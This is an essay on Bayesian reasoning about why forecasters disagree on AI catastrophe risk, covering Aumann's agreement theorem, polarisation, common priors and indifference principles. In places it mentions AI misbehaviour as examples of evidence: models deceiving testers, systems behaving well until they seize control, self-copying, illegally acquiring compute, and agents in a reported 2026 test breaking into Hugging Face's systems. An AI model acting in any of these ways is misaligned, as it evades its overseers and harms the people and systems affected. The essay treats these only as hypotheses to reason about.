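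How quickly the forecasters converge depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose a catastrophe is coming, and they get a series of independent test results like the report of a self-copying AI system, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Each result adds 1.2 bits of evidence on average, so about 14 of them would bring their forecasts within a percentage point of each other. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, they would need about 570 results.

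Catastrophe is a composite hypothesis, covering many scenarios that make different evidence likely. The discussion so far has treated it as a simple hypothesis, which gives each piece of evidence a single probability that both people accept. Suppose both forecasters divide catastrophes into sudden ones, in which AI systems behave well until they seize control, and gradual ones, in which serious incidents pile up first. They agree that the probability of a year without a serious incident is 0.9 if a sudden catastrophe is coming, 0.1 if a gradual one is, and 0.9 if none is. But she thinks sudden catastrophes make up four-fifths of the risk, and he thinks they make up one-fifth.

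They agree about what each kind of catastrophe would look like, but they give the same year different weight because they expect different kinds. For her, the probability of a quiet year given a catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the Bayes factor is 0.74 / 0.9 = 0.82. For him, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the factor is 0.29. A quiet year lowers her credence to 21.5% and his to 0.03%, and the gap grows to 9.9 bits. A year with a serious incident would raise hers to 46% and his to 0.7%, and the gap would shrink to 6.9 bits.

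### Agreeing about the data but not about what they mean

Acemoglu and his co-authors show that people can watch the same evidence forever, satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins condition and still disagree about the question they care about. In their example, the world is in state A or state B, and two people see an endless series of signals, each "a" or "b". In the standard model, everyone knows how often a signal matches the true state. If it matches 80% of the time, a long run with 80% "a" signals means the state is A, and a long run with 20% "a" signals means it is B.

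Now suppose that the two people are slightly unsure how reliable the signals are. One is 99% sure that the signals match the state between 79% and 81% of the time, and the other is 99% sure that they match it between 74% and 76% of the time (the numbers are invented). Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the signals carry no information about the state. If 80% of the signals are "a", the first person becomes almost certain of A. The other thought that frequency very unlikely in either state, so she concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to her prior. If their priors in A were 1/3 and 2/3, they end up at least 1/3 apart whatever frequency they observe. Before seeing any signals, each was nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other would not.

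The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still holds here, since both people come to expect 80% of future signals to be "a". But they never agree on whether the state is A, because no signal reveals it directly. Similarly, two AI researchers could come to predict equally well how often new models will deceive their testers, and still disagree about whether deception in tests means that a more capable model would try to take over.

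Acemoglu and colleagues defend keeping open the possibility that evidence means nothing. Their example is inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be close to proof, but residue at every site in the country would make the inspectors suspect their instruments. Evaluators would presumably also suspect a safety test that found scheming in every AI model, including ones far too simple to scheme.

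Small doubts don't always have such large effects. In one family of cases the paper analyses, disagreement lasts when people's doubts about the signals have "thick tails", meaning that extreme surprises remain fairly probable, and disappears when the tails are thin, as in the bell curve. Thin tails are hard to justify for AI, because nobody has checked a test result against an actual takeover. Two people may also come very close for a long time before finer details in the data separate them again.

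### When the same evidence drives people apart

In belief polarisation, two people see the same evidence and both become more confident in opposite views. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this can be rational, although psychologists have often treated it as proof of bias. They accept that it cannot happen if the two people agree on how probable the evidence is given each hypothesis, because they then share a Bayes factor and must move in the same direction. It becomes possible if the evidence also depends on a third factor on which the two people disagree.

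Jern and his co-authors' main example is a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Jern's team imagines a supporter who is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. An opponent is 20% confident that it deters crime and thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. Both expect a study to reach the correct result 90% of the time if the experts are right. If the experts are wrong, both expect the experts' bias to make either result equally likely.

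One study in each direction is then evidence that the experts are wrong. A particular mixed pair has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if they are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong. For the supporter, the pair has a probability of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.218 if the death penalty deters crime and 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.122 if it doesn't. The Bayes factor is about 1.8, so her credence rises from 80% to 88%. The same calculation with the sides reversed lowers the opponent's credence from 20% to 12%. Both become more confident in their original views because each thinks the experts are on the other side.

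The authors claim only that the results can't rule out the possibility that people in the experiment reasoned like this. The effect doesn't need carefully chosen numbers. When the authors generated probabilities at random for situations with a suitable third factor, about 5% to 12% of cases produced divergence.

Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* gives the general condition for shared evidence to push two people further apart. The more confident person becomes more confident and the less confident person becomes less so exactly when the first has a Bayes factor above 1 and the second has one below 1. The paper also shows that evidence can split people who agree. Suppose two people give a claim G probabilities of 10% and 90%, and both are about to watch a fair coin toss. Both give a probability of 50% to "either G is true and the coin lands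 heads, or G is false and it lands tails". If the coin lands heads, the first person's probability for that statement falls to 10% and the second person's rises to 90%.

Something similar could happen to people who now report the same probability of doom. Growiec and Prettner's two illustrations give probabilities of 19% and 20%. The first is based on a 50% chance that AI will outperform humans at all economically valuable work. If such AI arrived, the first figure would double to about 38%, while the second would stay at 20%.

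Jern and colleagues also discuss a 1991 experiment by Scott Plous that more closely resembles an AI incident. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and the opponents became more certain that it is unsafe. Both groups could have been reasoning properly if the supporters took "safe" to mean that faults get contained and the opponents took it to mean that faults don't occur.

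The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 could divide people in the same way. During an OpenAI test of hacking skills, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Afterwards OpenAI paused some of its training, and a US senator opened an inquiry. Someone who thinks safety depends on never losing control of a powerful system can see the break-in as a preview of something worse, while someone who thinks technologies become safe through accidents and repairs can see the response as a sign that society will correct its mistakes in time. If the concerned forecaster gives the whole episode a Bayes factor of 2 and the sceptical one gives it 1/2, her probability rises to 40%, his falls to 0.05%, and the gap between them grows from 8.4 to 10.4 bits.

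To be coherent, neither can have planned to become more confident whatever happened, so a year without any such episode should have lowered her credence slightly and raised his. If they judged the break-in and the response separately, they might agree that the break-in was bad news and the response good news, and differ only over which matters more.

### Do years without a catastrophe count as evidence?

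A February 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that evidence will not bring different priors about AI catastrophe together soon enough to be useful. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework arrives at roughly the same value given the evidence. The chance of an asteroid causing human extinction is canonical because routine observations of orbits provide direct evidence about it, which makes different models converge. The essay argues that the chance of AI catastrophe is not canonical, for two reasons related to evidence.

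Another year without disaster fits both a model in which AI is safe and one in which it kills everyone later. If both models predict the record so far equally well, the Bayes factor between them is about 1, and people keep the odds they started with. If they use a prior that favours claims with short descriptions, those odds depend on which explanations their framework makes simple. The essay accepts that the resulting disagreement has a limit, set by how hard it is to translate one framework into the other.

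The sudden catastrophes in the earlier example behave as the essay describes. After a long series of quiet years, the concerned forecaster would have ruled out gradual catastrophes, and her credence would settle at about 21%. It would fall no further, because she considers quiet years just as likely before a sudden catastrophe as in a safe world. The sceptic's credence would settle at about 0.02%, leaving them 10.4 bits apart.

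However, that example leaves out the date. Both forecasters were asked about a catastrophe by 2100, so each safe year rules out a catastrophe in that year. If they spread the risk evenly over the period, surviving the first half has a Bayes factor of 1/2 for both of them, and her estimate falls from 25% to 14%. If she had instead put 80% of her risk in the first ten years, ten safe years would take her estimate from 25% to about 6%. His would hardly change if he had spread his risk evenly, and the gap between them would narrow from 8.4 bits to 6.3. The essay's claim that even a thousand safe years would leave the priors untouched holds only for models in which the disaster can always be postponed, and a forecaster who has committed to a date doesn't have such a model.

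The essay's other argument is that a single event can move people with different frameworks in opposite directions. Its example is a new AI model that finds a large number of unknown security flaws. To someone with Yudkowsky's outlook, this could show that AI's abilities are growing faster than humans' ability to control them. To someone who sees AI as a risky surgery worth having, a comparison the essay takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it could be the warning that gets governments to act. If a substantial share of events are like this, the log-odds gap moves up and down at random instead of shrinking steadily.

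The number of events needed to close the gap depends heavily on the share that narrow it. Suppose each event changes the gap by one bit. To close a gap of 8.4 bits, the forecasters need about 8 events if every event narrows it, about 42 on average if 60% narrow it and 40% widen it, and about 420 if the split is 51% to 49%. If half or more of the events widen the gap, the average is infinite. The essay doesn't measure this share for AI, so its prediction that agreement will come far too late to be useful to policymakers is a conjecture. Two people who satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins condition cannot expect their probabilities to drift apart forever, but the probabilities could easily do so until 2100.

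The most direct reply to the essay is that the question of AI catastrophe is connected to other questions we have evidence about. Inhabitants of a planet that no large meteor had ever hit could still use physics to predict what an approaching one would do. People who argue about AI catastrophe likewise appeal to claims about how learning algorithms work, how companies compete and how governments respond to danger, and new evidence on all of these appears every day. Carlsmith's second premise, for example, is that there are strong incentives to build AI systems that make plans and understand power, which anyone can check against what companies are now building and selling. On this view, a perfect reasoner would already have more than enough evidence to make her prior irrelevant, and people disagree because they haven't worked through that evidence.

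The essay answers that even a large amount of evidence is no help unless it favours one model over another. If a model of doom and a model of safety both account for everything known about algorithms, politics and economics, none of that knowledge favours either. This is correct about two models that already fit all the data, but it assumes that such a pair exists and that both predicted the data equally well beforehand. A theory adjusted afterwards to fit each surprise deserves less credit than one that predicted it. One way to tell the difference is to check each side's record on forecasts whose dates have passed. But this reply to the essay describes a reasoner with unlimited patience, and it gives no reason to think that two actual people will finish working through the evidence before they need to act.

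### Precursors that both sides accept in advance

The essay proposes that rival camps agree on a precursor, an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and decide beforehand which way it should shift their beliefs, so that the evidence can help distinguish between their views. Its example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million worth of computing resources. Settling this in advance would stop either side from deciding afterwards that the event supported what they already thought.

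Two forecasters can agree on the direction of an update, and even on the exact Bayes factor, without closing the gap between them. If both give the precursor a factor of 10, its arrival takes her to 77% and him to 1%, and they are still 8.4 bits apart. Agreeing on the probability of catastrophe once the precursor has happened would help much more. Suppose both put that at 30% and accept that no catastrophe can happen without the precursor. For her overall credence to be 25%, she must think the precursor 83% likely, since 0.83 × 0.3 = 0.25. For his to be 0.1%, he must think it 0.33% likely, since 0.0033 × 0.3 = 0.001. They then disagree only about how likely the precursor is. If it happens, both move to 30%, and if 2100 arrives without it, both move to zero.

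The two forecasters would give this precursor very different Bayes factors, about 1.3 for her and 430 for him, because she already expected it and he would be astonished. The difference in their factors exactly cancels the difference in their priors, so people can converge without agreeing about the weight of evidence. But this works only if they meant the conditional probabilities they gave in advance. A sceptic who had agreed to 30% while sure that the precursor would never happen might, on seeing it, decide that he had agreed too quickly.

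## When exchanging opinions must end in agreement

People who disagree about AI catastrophe can learn from each other's opinions without waiting for new evidence about the world. If the two forecasters respect each other, the sceptical one can take the concerned one's 25% as a sign that she may know something alarming, and she can take his 0.1% as a sign that he may know something reassuring. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

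### Aumann's theorem

The theorem holds even if the two people have quite different evidence and neither knows what the other's evidence is.

The proof starts from a list of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual. A person's knowledge divides the list into cells, forming a partition. She can tell which cell contains the actual state, but she can't tell the states within that cell apart. Her posterior for an event is the share of her cell's prior probability that falls within the event.

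R is the set of all states that can be reached from the actual state by a series of moves, each to a state that one of the two people can't tell apart from the one before. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state in R, since each further move corresponds to one more "she knows that he knows". R contains only whole cells of each person's partition.

Now suppose it is common knowledge that her posterior for an event A is q₁ and his is q₂. She then has the posterior q₁ in every one of her cells in R, so within each cell the probability of A is q₁ times the probability of the cell. Adding up her cells gives

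P(A and R) = q₁ × P(R).

Adding up his cells gives P(A and R) = q₂ × P(R), so q₁ = q₂. The last step needs the common prior, because if the two people had different priors, the two equations would contain different probabilities for R, and q₁ and q₂ could differ.

### A conversation about nine states

The theorem applies to people whose posteriors are already common knowledge. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that people can reach this point by talking. If two people have a common prior and finite information partitions, and they take turns announcing their posteriors and revising them, they will agree after a finite number of announcements.

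Alice and Bob consider nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Alice's partition has the cells {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, and Bob's has {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. Each knows the other's partition. They want to know whether the actual state, which is 1, is in {3,4}.

| Announcement | Why | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | One of the three states in her cell is in {3,4} | The state is between 1 and 6, or she would have said 0 |
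| Bob: 1/2 | Two of the four states in his cell are in {3,4} | The state is between 1 and 4, or he would have said 0 |
| Alice: 1/3 | Nothing has changed for her | The state isn't 4, or she would now have said 1 |
| Bob: 1/3 | One of the three remaining states is in {3,4} | They agree |

Alice and Bob each knew the other's first number before anyone spoke. Alice could work out that Bob's cell was {1,2,3,4}, and Bob could work out that Alice would say 1/3, since she would say it in either of the cells he thought she might be in. So they disagreed and each knew it. This is consistent with the theorem because their posteriors were not yet common knowledge. For all Bob knew, the state was 4, and then Alice would have thought he might be in {5,6,7,8}, where his credence would be 0. The first two announcements told neither of them anything new about the state, but they assured Bob that Alice knew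 his number. When Alice then repeated her 1/3, Bob could rule out state 4.

This time, Bob's prior puts ten times as much weight on state 3 as on any other state. Alice keeps her equal weights, and each knows the other's prior. Alice says 1/3. Bob says 11/13, because states 3 and 4 have 11 of the 13 units of weight in his cell. Alice repeats 1/3, and Bob, having ruled out state 4, moves to 10/12, or 5/6. As before, both now know that the state is 1, 2 or 3 and have nothing left to learn from each other, but they stay at 1/3 and 5/6. Their odds, 1:2 and 5:1, differ by a factor of ten, the same factor by which Bob's prior favoured state 3. If the factor had been 333, Bob would have ended at 99.4%, and the two would be 8.4 bits apart, like the forecasters.

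### What a shared prior would do to 25% and 0.1%

Suppose the two forecasters did start from a common prior, and that her evidence and his are independent conditional on a catastrophe coming and conditional on none coming. Each can then work out the Bayes factor of the other's evidence from the other's credence. After a single exchange, both can multiply the prior odds by both factors and reach the same credence, which still depends on the prior they started from.

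| Shared prior | Bayes factor of her evidence | Bayes factor of his evidence | Both end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,333 | 10 | 77% |
| 1% | 33 | 1/10 | 3.2% |
| 10% | 3 | 1/111 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1/3 | 1/999 | 0.03% |

In the first row, both have learned something alarming, and they should end up more worried than either was alone. In the last row, both have learned something reassuring, and their estimates end up below 0.1%. An anonymous LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* contrasts this with haggling in a market, where one side bids 10%, the other bids 90%, and they settle somewhere in between. Aumann's reasoners instead treat each other's estimates as evidence of what the other has seen.

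For the same reason, people who already report the same number may have to change it. In the review's example, a coin is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails. Someone tosses it twice, and two people each see one toss, without knowing whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When they tell each other so, they both move to 94%. If they also told each other which toss they saw, they would end at 99% if the tosses were different and at 90% if they were the same. Similarly, two AI researchers who both say 25% may have reached that number independently or by reading the same three reports.

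A credence also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Aumann gives the example of two people who begin with no idea how a coin is biased. A credence of 2/3 that the next toss lands heads could come from seeing one head in one toss or three heads in four. The listener has to guess which, and the two may need several more rounds to agree.

People can even agree without sharing the information that would settle the question. If Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private, each will have a credence of 1/6 that the two numbers match, whatever they rolled. They agree, but neither learns what the other rolled, so they still don't know whether the numbers match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. With almost any small irregularity in the prior, such as slightly loaded dice, each roll leads to a different credence, so announcing the credence reveals the roll. But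 the listener then has to notice differences of a few tenths of a percentage point, which are lost when people round their credences about AI to "10%" or "25%".

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) identifies a condition, "rectangle substitutes", under which people who come to agree also come close to what their combined information supports. Roughly, each person's information must be less useful to someone who already has the other's. The dice violate this condition because either roll is useless without the other. Evidence about separate steps of an argument like Carlsmith's may violate it too, because the truth of the second premise matters more once the first is known to be true.

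### How much talk agreement takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proves that if two people with a common prior take turns announcing their credences, they will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ after at most 1/(δε²) announcements. They need at most 64 announcements to be within 25 percentage points with at least 75% probability, and at most 1,000 to be within 10 points with at least 90% probability. The limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows. This result contradicts Aaronson's earlier suspicion that honest people fail to agree because the necessary conversation would be absurdly long.

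The proof tracks the average squared credence over all the states in the shared prior. Consider all the cases in which Alice would say 30%. Once Bob has heard her, his credences in those cases average 30% but vary around it. His average squared credence therefore exceeds hers, by exactly the average squared difference between their credences. As long as they are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, this increase is more than δε². The average squared credence cannot exceed 1, so it can increase this way at most 1/(δε²) times. That many messages are also enough, up to a constant factor, if the speakers say only whether their credences are "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what someone who had heard only the conversation would expect.

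These limits measure agreement in percentage points, which makes them much less demanding for small probabilities. The two forecasters, at 25% and 0.1%, are already within 25 points of each other. Coming within one point with 90% probability could take up to 100,000 announcements, and even then one forecaster could be at 1% and the other at 0.001%, a gap of 10 bits.

The result also assumes that each speaker can compute a correct posterior every time. Aaronson designed a procedure for people with limited computing power, who can work out the answer in any given state and draw random states consistent with what either of them might know. The number of these operations doesn't grow with the amount they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even if they only want a 50% chance of coming within 50 percentage points of each other, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is 512, and 2 to the power of 512 has 155 digits. Aaronson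 calls the procedure impractical. *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World*, a LessWrong post, concludes from the amount of computation required that Aumann's theorem has no practical implications for bounded reasoners like us. That conclusion is too strong, because an upper bound for one procedure doesn't rule out a faster one, but Aaronson's bound doesn't show that two researchers could agree in a practical amount of time either.

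People who want to act together may choose a poor action if they aim only to agree. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies people who tell each other which action they expect to be best. It shows that the value of the action they agree on can fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

Long stand-offs are possible even with a common prior. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number of rounds, they could construct a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting credences until the last round and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they prove that almost any finite list of announcements could be the start of a rational conversation between people with a common prior. The only exception is a list in which one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree.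 A transcript of two AI researchers arguing for years without either changing their credence therefore cannot prove that their priors differ. It is still evidence that they do, because Aaronson's bound implies that people with a common prior would have considered a very long stand-off unlikely beforehand. Hundreds of such transcripts would be much stronger evidence than one.

### Whether AI researchers meet the conditions

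We can test whether a conversation fits the theory by trying to predict it. Aaronson imagines that Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a probability of 5%, and Alice replies with 90%. If they satisfy Aumann's conditions, Bob's next answer should be 90% on average, not the 10% or 15% we might expect him to give out of respect for her. Aaronson states this as a rule about what Alice should expect, which is too strong, because in the nine-state conversation she knew that Bob would answer her 1/3 with 1/2. The rule does hold for a listener who shares their prior and has heard only the conversation. After Alice's first 1/3, such a listener would expect Bob to say 1/2 with probability 4/6 and 0 with probability 2/6, which averages to 1/3.

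Real forecasters fail this test. After the sceptic hears the concerned forecaster say 25%, his reply should average 25%. But neither group moved much in the 2023 study, and anyone who remembers that would expect a reply close to 0.1%. At least one of the conditions must therefore be false of real forecasters.

Common knowledge is probably not the requirement that matters most. It is very strict, but the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) point out in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that high confidence is nearly as good. Suppose Alice and Bob would agree if both were sincere and understood each other, and each sees a 5% chance that one of these conditions fails. Each one's credence is then an average with 95% of the weight on a number they share, so they can differ by at most five points. A gap of 24.9 points would require each to see about a 25% chance of insincerity or misunderstanding, which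 is hard to believe of people who can summarise each other's arguments well. The limit constrains low credences less, since a 1% chance of misunderstanding is enough to keep one person at 0.1% and the other at 1.1%, although their odds differ by a factor of 11.

Honesty is more doubtful, at least in public. A company founder looking for investors has a reason to state a low probability of catastrophe, and a campaigner has a reason to state a high one. Researchers may also shade their estimates to avoid looking like cranks. Listeners could correct for these distortions if they knew how large they were, but usually they can only guess.

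Nobody updates without error, and Aumann thought that this might explain why people who respect each other still disagree. Each may suspect the other of the systematic biases that psychologists have documented. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021) extends the theory to people who make mistakes in processing information, and identifies five conditions on their reasoning that matter especially for consensus. Cowen and Hanson think that bias is a poor excuse for disagreeing. A person can correct for bias in her own hunches, just as a chief executive can correct for her subordinates' biases before making a statement. They also cite Hanson's theorem about people who can't compute everything their evidence implies but want to be as close as possible to a perfect Bayesian. If such people make a few simple calculations, they can knowingly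 disagree about a matter of fact only if they would also knowingly disagree about something to which private information is irrelevant, such as a question of pure calculation.

In practice, people don't know how to do the required reasoning. The LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes hearing that someone's credence is now 70% and having no idea what that implies about their evidence. It recommends sharing observations and analysis instead. The two forecasters would have to do that to find out whether their 8.4-bit difference comes from different information or different priors.

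### Cowen and Hanson on honest disagreement

Cowen and Hanson conclude that relaxing most of Aumann's assumptions makes little difference, but relaxing the assumption of a common prior makes a large one. They then consider which differences in priors could explain ordinary disagreement. Human DNA holds far too little information to encode an opinion on every topic that people later argue about, but it could encode the belief that one reasons better than other people. Chance affects how each person first encounters a topic, and people who trust their own reasoning over others' will keep whatever opinion results. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field.

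Cowen and Hanson leave open whether it is rational to have a prior that favours oneself, but they observe that people object to such beliefs in others, as when a school administrator thinks his own son deserves the award. People who disagree because they overrate themselves are therefore breaking a standard they apply to everyone else, and Cowen and Hanson call such disagreement dishonest. They mean that people deceive themselves rather than lie, since most feel that they believe what they say. They also don't think ignorance of the theorem explains the disagreement, because people who have studied it go on disagreeing as much as before. If Cowen and Hanson are right, the concerned forecaster stays at 25% because she trusts her own judgement more than the sceptic's, and he stays at 0.1% for the same reason.

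One reply is that a person may have good evidence of being more reliable. In Cowen and Hanson's example, two witnesses describe a car that sped away, and the one with better eyesight may give more weight to her own account. But then the short-sighted witness should give it more weight too. AI forecasters have no agreed equivalent of an eye test. A superforecaster can point to a record on short-range questions, and a safety researcher to years of studying the technology. Neither qualification clearly carries over to predicting human extinction by 2100, so the two could disagree in good faith about which counts for more. Cowen and Hanson would answer that the two should pool what they know on this question as well, and it does look suspicious if everyone decides that their own qualification is the important one.

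The standards people profess are also less clear than Cowen and Hanson suggest. Cowen and Hanson themselves note that people look down on those who agree too easily and lack "the courage of their convictions". If people admire holding out but also condemn self-flattery, a stubborn forecaster may be following one common standard while breaking another.

Some people also have aims other than the truth. A commenter on Hanson's post *Disagreement Debate Status?* argues that rational agents who don't put truth first can easily have differences that no discussion will remove. Cowen and Hanson accept that unreasonable optimism about a project can make a scientist work harder and so advance knowledge. Similarly, a researcher who overestimates the danger from AI may do safety work that nobody else would have done. This would make her 25% estimate useful to her, but it would give the sceptic no reason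 to believe it.

### The economists' dispute over common priors

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people's probabilities should differ only because of differences in the information they have received, a view Aumann named the Harsanyi doctrine. Economists build this assumption into most of their models of people with different information. In 1976 Aumann thought his theorem might count against the doctrine, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He later became one of its main defenders.

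Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. In Savage's theory of rational choice, a person's choices determine both, and neither has to match anyone else's. Probabilities, unlike tastes, concern claims that will turn out true or false, so one forecaster can be more accurate than another. But this difference doesn't explain why two forecasters must agree before any evidence shows which one is more accurate.

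Economists also like the common prior assumption because it limits what a model can explain. They worry that if a modeller can give each person any prior, the model can fit almost any behaviour. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* denies that "anything can happen" without a common prior. For example, if two people's priors differ only slightly, it can't be common knowledge that both expect a large gain from a bet with each other.

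Faruk Gul criticised Aumann's position in 1998, and Aumann replied the same year. As Hanson (2006) describes the dispute, Aumann held that common priors follow from common knowledge of rationality, since rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. Gul, like Morris, was not persuaded, and his objection concerned what a prior is. In some models, there is an actual earlier time, before the cards are dealt, when everyone has the same information. In others, the prior is a mathematical device for describing people's current beliefs, and nobody ever held it. The forecasters are in the second situation, so the claim that they share an initial prior is about earlier versions of them who never existed.

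Economists can state the common prior assumption without referring to an earlier time. With finitely many states, people's present beliefs are consistent with a common prior exactly when there is no bet among them for which it is common knowledge that they all expect to gain. The two forecasters fail this test if their credences are common knowledge. Suppose he sells her a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and ignore the difficulty of collecting. She thinks the ticket is worth $25 and expects to gain $15, while he thinks it is worth 10 cents and expects to gain $9.90. If they had a common prior, his eagerness to sell would make her reconsider. This test answers the complaint that the assumption is meaningless, but it doesn't show that rational people must satisfy the assumption.

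Cowen and Hanson mention an argument that people who exchange opinions must end up agreeing, which extends the Dutch book from one person to a group. A bookmaker could buy the ticket from the sceptic for 10 cents and sell it to the concerned forecaster for $25. Each considers the price fair, and between them they lose $24.90 whether or not there is a catastrophe. A single person with both sets of prices would be incoherent, but the two forecasters have separate money and neither is certain to lose. The sceptic comes out 10 cents ahead if there is no catastrophe, and the concerned forecaster comes out $75 ahead if there is one. The guaranteed joint loss gives them a reason to settle on one number only if they share it, as the members of a company board or a government do.

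## Rules for choosing a prior when a risk has no precedent

Aumann's theorem requires a common prior but doesn't identify one. If a rule determined the prior that every rational person must start from, the two forecasters would have a common prior even though they never shared an earlier state of mind. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such rules. Each yields at least one probability of AI catastrophe, and most yield more than one.

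### Indifference

The oldest rule assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when we have no reason to favour any of them. Pierre-Simon Laplace built his account of probability on it, and John Maynard Keynes later named it the principle of indifference. It works well in games of chance. A contestant who knows only that a prize is behind one of three doors should give each door 1/3.

If every alternative gets equal probability, the probability of AI catastrophe depends on how someone lists the alternatives. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets 1/2. If it is "nobody builds advanced AI", "advanced AI arrives safely" and "advanced AI causes a catastrophe", catastrophe gets 1/3. In a simplified version of Carlsmith's argument, a catastrophe requires six independent premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise 1/2 will arrive at 1/64, or about 1.6%.

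The rule can produce both numbers in the running example, since two premises at 1/2 each give 25% and ten give just under 0.1%. The concerned and the sceptical forecaster could therefore be equally undecided about every step and differ only in how many steps they divide the path to disaster into.

Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that the problem also arises for continuous quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a simple version. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every side length is equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2. Those same cubes have face areas under 1/4 of a square foot and volumes under 1/8 of a cubic foot, so the probability of getting one is 1/4 if every area is equally likely and 1/8 if every volume is equally likely.

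Forecasts of AI progress have the same problem. Suppose we know only that some measure of AI capability has a doubling time between one and four years. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, the probability that it is under two years is 1/3. We can also express the range as a speed, from a quarter of a doubling to one doubling per year. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the probability of a doubling time under two years is 2/3.

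Defenders of indifference say that assigning unequal probabilities claims knowledge the person doesn't have. The probability theorist Terrence Fine answered that someone ignorant about the alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, and the rule gives different probabilities depending on how they are grouped. Physics suggests that the right grouping can be a matter of fact, which people can't discover by reflecting on their own ignorance. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If the particles are distinguishable, there are four arrangements, and giving each the same probability makes the chance that both particles are in the same state 1/2. If swapping them makes no difference, there are three arrangements, and the chance is 2/3. If they cannot share a state, it is zero. Photons follow the 2/3 pattern, electrons never share a state, and no known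 particle follows the 1/2 pattern.

### Maximum entropy and invariance

The physicist E. T. Jaynes generalised indifference to cases in which people know something. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is highest when the probabilities are equal and falls to zero when one of them is 1. Jaynes's rule is to find all the assignments that fit what is known and choose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds the least information.

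Suppose the alternatives are no advanced AI, safe AI and catastrophic AI. With no other information, the maximum entropy rule gives each a probability of 1/3. Now suppose the evidence fixes the probability of advanced AI by 2100 at 80%. No advanced AI then gets 20%, and the other 80% can be divided in any way. Giving 60% to safe AI and 20% to catastrophe has an entropy of 1.37 bits, while giving 40% to each has 1.52 bits, the highest possible, so the rule gives catastrophe 40%. If the forecaster had listed sudden and gradual catastrophes as separate outcomes, the rule would divide the 80% into three equal parts, and the total for catastrophe would be 53%.

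Few people would accept 40%, because they think they know more than the rule has used. Suppose the evidence also shows that advanced AI would have at most a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The rule then gives catastrophe the highest probability this limit allows, which is 5% of 80%, or 4%. The limit would have to be 31% to produce the concerned forecaster's 25%, and 0.125% to produce the sceptic's 0.1%. Both could follow the rule perfectly and still disagree as much as before, because maximum entropy only fills in what the constraints leave open, and they disagree about which constraints the evidence supports.

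To deal with paradoxes like Bertrand's, Jaynes added an invariance condition, which requires people to assign the same probabilities in any two problems where they have the same knowledge. In the doubling-time example, someone who has no more reason to think in terms of times than speeds should get the same answer from both. Spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the doubling time achieves this, and gives a doubling time under two years a probability of 1/2 either way. The method fails for the cubes in Bertrand's factory, which can be as small as one likes, because an even spread over the logarithms of their sizes would have an infinite total probability.

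Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that the only two ways to resolve the paradox are to show that its versions are different problems or to show, as Jaynes tried to, that the problem has a single right answer. Applying Jaynes's approach to AI catastrophe requires specifying which changes of description leave our knowledge the same. Swapping "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would do so only if we knew nothing relevant to either. A prior also cannot respect every symmetry that looks reasonable, because some contradict each other.

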